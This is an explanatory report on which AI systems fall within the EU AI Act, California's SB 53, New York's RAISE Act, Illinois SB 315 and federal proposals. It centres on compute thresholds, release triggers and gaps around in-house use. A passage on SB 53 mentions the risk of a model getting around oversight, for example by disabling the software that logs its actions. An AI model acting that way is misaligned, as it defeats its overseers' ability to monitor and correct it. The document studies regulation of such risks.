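# How AI systems fall outside regulation: the legal triggers that decide which systems are covered

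## What a legal trigger is and how AI laws decide what they cover

Since 2024 the European Union and three US states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the US federal government has set up a voluntary scheme for testing them. Each of these regimes applies only under certain conditions. For example, a company must have released a model, trained it with more than a certain amount of computing, or earned more than a certain sum in a year. Such a condition is called a trigger. Until it is met, the law's duties apply to nobody, however capable the system is.

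Triggers matter because two laws with nearly identical duties can cover quite different sets of systems. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine state, European and industry texts. All nine include four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. But they differ on which developers, models and harms they cover.

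### Kinds of trigger

A trigger may concern an event, a developer, an object or a place, and most laws combine several.

The most common triggering event is release, or external deployment, which means making a system available to customers, partners or the public. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a company deploys a model when it lets an outsider use, copy or alter the model, or build it into other software. Sharing the model with an outside firm mainly for evaluation does not count. EU law uses two events. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. It puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use in the EU, whether to a customer or for its own purposes. In-house use, or internal deployment, means that a developer uses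 a system for real work only inside its own organisation. Accidents can also be triggers. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which covers a short list of events such as a loss of control that injures someone.

Some triggers depend on the developer's size, role or legal form. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have applied to operators of large computing clusters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, is a version from before enactment. It defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so a government agency that trained its own model would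 not be a developer under it.

AI laws usually measure the model itself by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation on numbers with a decimal point. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take 20,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, about two months. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

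Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But it is a rough indicator, and Newsom warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The choice of threshold also greatly affects how many models a law covers. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25, the EU's threshold for its heaviest duties, and 10^26.

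The state laws define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model built only to forecast the weather would not qualify, however much compute was used to train it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order behind the federal testing scheme, uses "covered frontier models" to mean those that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates after a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order mentions no amount of compute. The EU's term, "general-purpose AI model", means a model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many systems. It covers much smaller models, with basic duties starting at 10^23 operations, according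 to CSIS.

Coverage can also depend on a system's intended purpose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by the MIT researchers Kwon and Casper (2026), explains that the EU AI Act excludes systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. The way a developer releases a model can matter too. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Users of a closed model send requests to the company's servers and never hold the weights. The federal testing scheme excludes open-weight models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

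Place triggers tie a law to a territory. From January 2027, the engrossed Illinois text requires a large developer to file a statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". New York's law has similar wording.

Under SB 53, a developer's duties depend on both training compute and revenue. Suppose a company has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $40 million last year. It became a frontier developer when it started the training run, so it must report critical safety incidents. When it releases the model, it must also publish a short transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. If its revenue were $600 million, it would be a large frontier developer. It would then also have to publish a safety framework and fuller transparency reports, and send California's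 Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use. If the company had instead planned and carried out a run of only 9 × 10^25 operations, it would have none of these duties at either level of revenue.

### Three ways to go uncovered

A system can lie entirely outside a law's scope. SB 53 does not cover the model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and its developer could bring it into scope only by training it further.

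A law can also cover a system before any duty applies. If the company with $40 million in revenue keeps its frontier model in-house, it does not have to provide a transparency report, because it has not deployed the model.

A duty can also apply to a system that no authority knows exists. A large developer could use a new model internally without telling the Office of Emergency Services, and the state would have no independent way to find out.

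Legislators can close a gap in scope by changing a definition, and they can make a dormant duty apply sooner by tying it to an earlier event. Neither change reveals a system that a company has kept secret. Finding such a system takes reporting, inspection or employees who are willing to speak.

Kwon and Casper argue that hidden systems create a circular problem for regulators. To establish authority over a developer, a regulator needs to know how much compute the developer used, what the model can do and who is using it, but it cannot compel the developer to disclose those facts until it has established that authority. Their main example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, but the department could request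 these only from companies it knew were covered.

Regulators can identify the companies an AI law covers more easily than the models. Few firms can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight of them, all well known. California officials can guess which companies to ask, but not which unreleased models those companies are running or what they use them for. New York and Illinois have chosen to register developers, which mostly gives the states the companies' names. The Illinois filing must identify the company, its offices, its principal owners and its contact persons. The bill does not list the company's models among the required items, though it lets the state agency ask for more.

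### Why most triggers sit at release

Kwon and Casper trace the preference for release as a legal trigger to product-safety law. A manufacturer finishes designing a kettle before selling it, and a dangerous kettle mostly injures customers, so the point of sale is a sensible time for checks. Rules built on this pattern assume that development ends before use begins and that harm comes from use outside the company, so they impose duties when a product enters the market.

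Release is also a practical trigger. It happens in public, on a particular date, to a particular version of the model. Regulators can then learn a good deal from user complaints, outside research, press coverage and competitors' analysis without having to ask the developer. In-house use produces none of this evidence and may have no clear beginning. Staff may try a model on one task, then on several, until the organisation depends on it, and the developer may keep retraining it throughout. A law that applied to every experiment would avoid having to decide when use began, but Kwon and Casper acknowledge that it would burden ordinary research.

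Their account of where release triggers come from is an inference from the structure of the laws, not from records of what the drafters intended. The text of SB 53 partly supports it. In the opening findings, the California Legislature describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, which is the product-safety view. But the statute also defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The legislators evidently understood that a model could do damage before anyone outside the company had access to it, but they still tied the main public report to release.

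Other branches of safety law apply earlier. Drug companies in the United States must submit their trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities. AI resembles these cases more than it resembles consumer products like kettles in at least one respect, because its development and use overlap. A developer can set a model to write code and run experiments for its successor, often with fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems than any customer's version has. A law triggered by release applies to neither this use nor the development it supports.

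The federal scheme also ties its timing to release, even though it concerns national security. Under the White House order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. Axios reports that at meetings in August 2026, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, rather than early-stage ones.

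### The main regimes

The California, New York and Illinois laws share a template, including definitions and thresholds, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026. Its act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including a yearly independent audit, do not apply until January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The engrossed text also delays the duty to publish a safety framework until then.

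The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice for those models, published a few weeks earlier, sets out in detail how a company can meet those duties. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, which covers only models that the Act already covers.

The federal scheme is the hardest to describe because the government has not published it. The executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days and specified that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know its scope only through people who described it to Axios. They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities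 and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The order also contains no public definition of a covered frontier model, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Principal trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Placing a model on the EU market; heavier duties from 10^25 operations or by official designation |
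| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Published 10 July 2025; voluntary | A provider's signature, for models the Act already covers |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million; public model reports need a release |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus activity in New York |
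| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus activity in Illinois |
| US federal testing framework | Finalised August 2026; voluntary; text unpublished as of 10 September | A developer's choice to take part, for a closed model that the NSA director designates, ahead of a planned release |

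## Release and in-house use in US state and federal texts

A developer can use a model for months before giving anyone else access. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, so it begins when staff can first use the system. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition but add that the system must be functioning, performing tasks and producing value for the company, so a model that engineers are still building does not count.

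During development, engineers train a model and nobody relies on its output. During testing, staff or outside evaluators run the model to learn about it, for example whether it can write working malware. In-house use begins when the company keeps the output, such as code for its products or a plan for its next experiments. Release comes when someone outside the company gets access. Testing and in-house use differ mainly in purpose, and one session can serve both. For example, an engineer who gives a new model a real bug to fix, to see how well it performs, is both testing the model and using it.

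Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety group Apollo Research, reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU. They found that "deploy" could be interpreted in most of these texts to mean more than public or commercial release. California ruled out that interpretation a few months later.

### What California requires before release

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" to cover only access by a third party, so a developer never has to publish a transparency report for a model that stays in-house, however heavily its staff use it. A developer that releases a model can publish the report on the day of release, even if its staff have already used the model extensively. The law does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether a subsidiary that receives the model counts as one.

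Other clauses apply before a model is released. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers all its frontier models, released or not. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight mechanisms, for example by disabling the software that logs its actions. It must also explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering by staff or outsiders.

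A separate clause requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally".

The company must send summaries of its in-house risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The duty to report critical safety incidents also applies before release, and the state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved in-house use.

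These clauses bind developers less tightly than they may appear to, because the Legislature listed the topics a framework must cover but let developers decide the content. A developer must follow its own framework and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that has promised to reassess its in-house models every month is therefore legally required to do so, while one that has promised to reassess them "as appropriate" has a much weaker duty.

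The summaries are limited in the same way, because a company must summarise "any assessment" of in-house risk, but the summary clause does not itself require one. In a quarter when the framework requires no assessment, the company may have nothing to send. Outsiders can read the company's general method for handling in-house risk, apart from any redactions, but the law gives them no right to see the results for a particular unreleased model.

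### The meaning of "extensively"

The word "extensively" appears only in the review clause, which requires a company to review its assessments and safeguards before it uses a model extensively in-house. The duties to manage in-house risk and to send summaries cover any amount of internal use, so Kwon and Casper overstate the word's reach when they describe extensive use as the threshold for regulatory obligations in general.

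That checkpoint still matters, but the law does not specify where it falls. Kwon and Casper point out that the text gives no guidance on whether to measure the duration of use, its volume, the model's integration with other systems or the company's reliance on its output. These measures can conflict. Suppose three engineers run 2,000 copies of a model around the clock for two weeks to search for faster training methods. With three users and a two-week duration, this looks like a small trial, but the copies run for 672,000 hours in total, about as many as 8,400 full-time employees would work in the same period. The company's reliance on the output depends on what it does with any method the model finds.

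A company could define "extensively" in its framework. The public could then read the definition, and the state's Attorney General could hold the company to it. But each review takes time, which gives the company a reason to set a high threshold for extensive use.

The clause also relies on somebody making a decision, but in-house use can spread from team to team without any manager having to approve the change as a whole.

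A loose word has some merit. It spares companies a formal review of every small experiment, and they would be tempted to stay just below a fixed number. Kwon and Casper consider two replacements. Lawmakers could base the rule on what a model does, requiring a review once the organisation relies on it for consequential work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Or they could cap the total computing a model uses while running, not in training. The functional test follows the risk more closely, but regulators would depend on the company's account of the facts. A computing cap is easier to check, though it might catch a harmless job like translating millions of documents and miss a few short but dangerous runs.

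New York has the clearest route to a definition, because its law gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services a general power to make rules. The California and Illinois acts grant no such general power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, to only three of SB 53's definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

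### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, after negotiating changes with legislators, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Kwon and Casper published their analysis in January, before she signed it, but the in-house clauses they discuss also appear, under different numbers, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended. The Illinois General Assembly used almost identical wording for these clauses in the enrolled text of SB 315, the version that both chambers passed.

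| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report on a model | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release |
| Framework covering in-house risk, with a review before "extensive" in-house use | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of in-house risk assessments | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts |
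| Filing before developing or operating a model in the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer that wanted to send summaries every six months would only have to notify California in writing and be prepared to defend the interval as reasonable, but in New York and Illinois it would need the state's agreement. New York also requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe how the company "approaches" each one.

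The filing requirement in New York and Illinois is the only one of these duties that a large developer must meet before it starts work on a model, so the developer cannot avoid it by keeping the model in-house. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

Illinois's framework requirement begins in 2028, but the clause requiring summaries every three months has no start date of its own, so it appears to apply when the act takes effect in January 2027. For a year, a developer would have to give Illinois summaries of any assessments it made, though the state would not yet require a framework for making them. Most companies will already have a framework because of SB 53.

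Once the Illinois audit starts, it will cover the whole section on frameworks, including the in-house clauses. Auditors will therefore have to decide whether a company's interpretation of "extensively" is acceptable, and they may give the word a working definition before any court does.

Illinois also defines "deploy" slightly more narrowly than California and New York do. All three laws exclude sharing a model with a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, but Illinois also excludes sharing it mainly for research. A company could let a university laboratory study how an unreleased model reasons and owe no transparency report in Illinois. To avoid the report in California or New York, the company would have to argue that the study counted as evaluation.

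### Two federal bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, combines a broad definition of a developer with a narrow definition of deployment. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The programme would cover anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Taking steps to start the training run would be enough for a developer to be covered, whatever its revenue.

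Every covered developer would have to take part in the programme and supply materials on request. The bill would also prohibit anyone from deploying a system without meeting those duties, but it defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. A company that kept its model in-house could not break the prohibition, whatever it used the model for. Kwon and Casper think such a company would still arguably be a covered developer if automating its own research counts as use in commerce.

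They conclude that the bill provides no way to enforce its duties on a purely in-house system, but the penalty clause suggests otherwise. It sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violating either the prohibition or the duty to take part and supply materials, and that duty does not depend on deployment. A developer that refused for 30 days to hand over the weights of an in-house model would owe at least $30 million. The department would still have to know whom to ask, which is the difficulty Kwon and Casper raise about hidden systems.

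The bill has not advanced since it went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 a tracking page, wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also before the U.S. Congress, deals with in-house use more directly. It keeps the states' definition of "deploy", so release would still trigger public reports. But it drops the word "extensively", so a large developer's framework would have to explain how the company reviews its assessments to decide whether to use a model internally at all. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess risks from both in-house use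 and release. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend in-house use that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state laws gives any official.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as introduced on 23 July and pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. AI bills have generally moved slowly in the House, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the floor. A federal law could weaken the state clauses, because the draft package behind the FRONTIER Act included a three-year limit on state legislation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

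### A model that changes every week

Developers tend to release models in distinct versions because customers need products that behave consistently, and this gives regulators something fixed to assess. Kwon and Casper observe that in-house models don't face this pressure. A company can retrain one on its own code, connect it to new tools, let it direct other models, or split it into variants that then develop separately, so an assessment can be out of date within weeks.

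Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily throughout February. By March its capabilities may be very different, but the company need not disclose anything new if its own criteria treat each change as immaterial. Kwon and Casper take those criteria from a clause on models that a developer has "substantially modified", but in all three state laws that clause applies only to the reports due at release. None of the laws sets out how much a model kept in-house must change before it needs a new assessment. The gap is therefore wider than Kwon and Casper suggest, though a company's own framework may fill it.

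A hypothetical company has offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago and revenue well above $500 million. It has trained a new model using 3 × 10^26 operations, published a framework under SB 53 and filed its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois.

On 11 January 2027, ten staff begin trying the model on research tasks. The framework already applies to the model, so the company must handle in-house risk as the framework describes. The company assesses the model that week, and it scores 40 out of 100 on a test of how well it does research unaided. The company does not regard ten users as extensive use, so it does not review the model further. It does not have to publish a report on the model, because no third party has access.

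From 18 January, the company retrains the model every Monday. Its framework requires a new assessment whenever a change raises the test score by at least 5 points over the previous version. Each retraining adds only 3 points, so the company never reassesses, even though the score reaches 76 after the twelfth retraining on 5 April. If the framework compared each version with the one last assessed, the second retraining, on 25 January, would have required a new assessment because the score had risen by 6 points. The state laws let the company choose which comparison to use.

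At the end of March, the company must send a summary to California, New York and, apparently, Illinois. The only assessment it has to summarise is from January, so the summary accurately describes a model that scored 40 and had ten users, although the current version scores 73 and has many more users. All three states forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so presenting the January results as current would be legally risky. A violation would be harder to prove if the company gave the date of the assessment and said nothing more.

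By mid-April, the model is designing and running much of the company's research. That is extensive use on almost any reading, so the review clause should now apply in California and New York. The company might reply that nobody decided to use the model extensively, since each team adopted it when it proved useful. An attorney general could answer that the managers who approved the computing budget for this work made that decision. The argument would not arise in Illinois, because the framework requirement there does not take effect for more than eight months.

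Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the company would have become a covered developer when it took steps to start the training run. The Department of Energy could demand the April version's weights if it knew about the model, but the prohibition on deployment would not apply on any of these dates. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have had to decide in January, based on its risk assessment, whether even ten people should use the model. The weekly retraining would probably not count as a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. But if the company were large enough to need an outside verifier, the verifier would have to report within seven days of concluding that changes to the model had invalidated its earlier findings.

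If the company releases the model on 1 September, the state laws require it to publish a transparency report by that day, including a summary of its risk assessments. By then, its staff will have used the model for nearly eight months, and the report may be the first public document to mention the model.

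## Whether the EU AI Act reaches models that are never released

California's SB 53 refers directly to in-house use. The EU AI Act has no equivalent clause, so lawyers have to work out from its definitions whether it covers a company that builds AI only for itself. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems, so the answer may differ between the two. A model is the trained network, while a system is one or more models together with the software, hardware and permissions that make them useful, such as a chat window or access to a company's code.

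In the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) concludes that the Act arguably covers most in-house use of AI in the EU, while calling the question open. The commentary develops an earlier memorandum, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). The argument is strong for AI systems but weaker for general-purpose models, to which the Act's duties on large-scale risk apply.

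### Systems for a company's own use

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU, wherever the providers are based. Pistillo argues that this includes in-house systems, because under Article 3(11) a company can put a system into service by supplying it either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Act does not define "supply", so Pistillo borrows its meaning from other EU product laws, where supplying something amounts to making it available. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its own documents, and that use can be internal.

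The Act's other definitions don't exclude systems used only inside a company. A company can be a provider even if it charges nothing for its system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, and this definition doesn't require users outside the company. So a company puts an AI system into service when it gives engineers in its Dublin office a coding agent that customers will never see.

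The argument relies mostly on the words "for own use", which would have little point if the Act covered only systems that a company supplies to others.

Article 2(1) also covers two situations in which the developer is outside the EU. Under point (b), the Act applies to deployers in the EU, meaning any organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority. The Act could therefore apply when staff in Paris use an American parent company's internal coding agent. Under point (c), the Act applies to foreign providers and deployers when someone uses a system's output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs a research system abroad and sends the results to its European staff, who work with them.

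A system that falls within the Act may still face few requirements. The Act's heaviest duties on systems apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. An in-house hiring tool would have to meet those duties, but an agent that writes code or plans experiments usually would not. The duties that address large-scale harm from advanced AI apply to general-purpose models rather than to systems.

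### The harder case of general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious, widespread harm from the most capable models. That model's provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

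Article 2(1)(a) covers providers of general-purpose AI models only when they place a model on the market. For AI systems it also covers putting into service, and a company could reasonably argue that legislators left this out for models on purpose. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the definitions of model, provider and placing on the market together make release a precondition for the provider's duties, and calls this a structural gap in the Act.

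Pistillo suggests two ways to apply the Act to unreleased models despite its wording. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly, so that it includes making a model available for use in the provider's own business. Pistillo concedes that a court may reject this reading because it would leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

Pistillo prefers an argument from Recital 97, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. If a provider builds its own general-purpose model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. A model can do little useful work until a company connects it to tools, data and computing power, which makes it part of a system. Once staff start using that system in the EU, the company has put it into service. On this argument, the only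 models outside the Act would be those that staff use without any system around them, which are rare at leading companies.

Pistillo adds that covering in-house systems but not in-house general-purpose models would be perverse, because the Act would then apply to a company's narrow internal tools but not to its most capable models.

The argument depends on how much legal weight a recital has. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret unclear articles but does not let them override clear ones. Pistillo relies on that limit to reject a generous reading of another recital, on scientific research. A company could use the same limit against Recital 97, arguing that "placing on the market" plainly requires a market and that no recital can make the internal use of a coding agent count as supplying one.

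### What Recital 97 exempts

The next sentence of Recital 97, however, says that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use does not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception in a footnote but does not address it in the main argument. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception overrides the rule about a provider's own systems, so building a model into an internal system cannot be enough by itself to trigger the duties.

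The Commission has adopted the same test. Its July 2025 guidelines give examples of placing a model on the market, which are listed in a law firm summary, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). Most are ordinary releases, such as offering a download or a chatbot. The last covers internal processes, but only if they are essential to something the company supplies to outsiders or affect the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo cites this example to support the broad reading of "placing on the market" but quotes only the words "internal processes" and omits the condition that follows.

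The guidelines and the exception are consistent once the exception's condition is restored. The recital exempts in-house use only if it is not essential to a product or service provided to others and does not affect anyone's rights. The guidelines cover in-house use that fails either condition. A model that drafts a bank's replies to customers may be essential to its service, and a model that ranks job applicants affects their rights. A model that summarises the minutes of staff meetings probably meets both conditions for the exemption, so the company would not owe the Act's duties for models.

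Neither text explains "essential". Suppose a company sells a chatbot and uses an unreleased model to write a tenth of the chatbot's code. The company could drop the model and lose little. Two years later, the model writes nine-tenths of the code, and the remaining engineers could not maintain the chatbot without it. The model has probably become essential by then, but it is unclear when. The company might also argue that the test applies to the chatbot it already sells, which would keep running without the model, and not to the next version.

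Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential for harm (text as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). This sentence comes directly after the exception for internal processes, so the natural reading is that the exception does not apply to these models. On that reading, the provider of an unreleased model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have obligations even if the model were used only to summarise minutes.

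A narrower reading is that "always" means the relevant duties apply without exception to a systemic-risk model once a company has placed it on the market. This reading makes the recital consistent with Article 2(1)(a), but the sentence then has much less effect. The Commission's example of internal processes does not show which reading is correct, because it applies the same condition to every general-purpose model and does not treat those with systemic risk separately.

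The broader reading seems to better explain why the sentence appears where it does, and it gives supporters of coverage a stronger argument than integration into a system does. But it still relies on a recital for something the article leaves out. Counting in-house use would also have an odd result, because providers must publish a summary of the training content of every model they place on the market. A company would have to publish one even for a model it had never announced.

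### The research exclusions

Two clauses in Article 2 exclude research from the Act, and companies could rely on either to keep in-house models out of scope.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model from the Act until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. This exclusion covers work done *on* an AI, such as training it or testing whether it can follow instructions. Pistillo argues that it does not cover work done *by* an AI that staff already rely on, because the company has then put the system into service. Recital 25 supports this reading by keeping the Act's duties in place for any covered system that a company puts into service as a result of its research.

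The boundary of the exclusion is still uncertain. Pistillo notes that it might cover every step up to and including fine-tuning, or only some of them. Because testing and real use overlap, a company could describe months of use as a long trial.

For general-purpose models, the exclusion in Article 3(63) may be a bigger obstacle to coverage than Article 2(8), because it refers to models used *for* research and development before they reach the market. A company whose in-house model designs training methods could argue that this describes its model. Pistillo would answer that the company placed the model on the market when it built the model into an internal system, so the exclusion no longer applies. The company could reply that the rule in Recital 97 concerns only general-purpose models, and that a model used for research before release is not one. Both arguments are circular. Recital 97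 supports Pistillo slightly, because it limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. But a company that uses a model only to develop other models could claim to meet that condition too.

Article 2(6), by contrast, can exempt an AI permanently, even while staff are using it. It excludes systems and models that a company has "specifically developed" and begun to use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Pistillo reads "specifically" and "sole" to mean that science must be the only reason for both building the AI and using it. Recital 25 gives this reading some support, because it keeps other systems that people may use for research within the Act and treats "product-oriented" research as a separate category.

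The Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research but defines neither. Pistillo looks for definitions in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes the same distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means scientific work connected with developing a product or further developing a substance, and it can take place in a pilot plant or at full production scale. Pistillo derives two tests from these definitions, one based on the scale of the research and the other on its purpose.

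Scale is not a good test of whether AI work is scientific research. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, yet its work is clearly scientific. Purpose is a better guide, but a company can start with a theoretical question and end up with a new method for training its products.

Other EU laws also support a broader exemption. A recital in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, interprets scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. If a court applied that meaning to the AI Act, Article 2(6) could exempt much of AI companies' in-house work. Recital 25 of the AI Act makes this less likely because it mentions product-oriented research, a category that would have little purpose under such a broad definition.

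### Three in-house models

Suppose that a company has staff in the EU and uses three models that it never intends to release.

The company built the first model only to study interpretability, the question of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs. OpenAI has done this kind of work with small models similar in design to GPT-2, an early language model, forcing most of the weights to zero to make the remaining computations easier to trace. The first model meets Pistillo's tests of scale and purpose, so Article 2(6) should exempt it. Article 2(8) may also exempt it, because researchers who only study a model are not relying on it for other work. If the company later used the findings to improve a product, the model would probably stay exempt, since the company built it for science and Article 2(6) extends to output.

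The second model writes training code for the company's commercial models and looks for ways to use the company's chips more efficiently. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini models, has done similar work and helped make Gemini's training more efficient. Pistillo classes such improvements as product-oriented, so Article 2(6) does not exempt the system. Article 2(8) does not exempt it either once engineers depend on it. The Act therefore probably covers the system.

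The duties for general-purpose models are less certain to apply. The company could argue that the in-house model is not essential because it could still train its products without it, only more slowly. The Commission could answer that the in-house model now writes the code that creates the commercial models, which are the company's product. If the in-house model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Commission could also rely on the word "always" in Recital 97. The company could still invoke the research exclusion in Article 3(63), and the outcome on that point is the hardest to predict.

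The third model is used for interpretability 95% of the time and for commercial training code the other 5%. Science is not its sole purpose, so on a strict reading Article 2(6) does not exempt it. The company might try to build separate systems for interpretability and commercial work, both running on the same model. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether a system built only for science can be exempt when the model it runs on was not built only for science. Even if it can, the commercial system would remain within the Act, and the duties on the shared model would raise the same questions as in the previous case.

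If the company moved its interpretability model to commercial work in June, it could no longer claim that science was the model's sole purpose. But a model built for commercial work and moved to science in June would not gain the exemption, at least on Pistillo's reading, because the company did not develop it specifically for science. A regulator applying these rules would depend heavily on the company's own records of why it built each model and what staff used it for.

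### The early life of a model that will be released

A company that intends to release a model has a different legal position, even while only its own staff can use it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. From then on, providers of models with systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce those risks.

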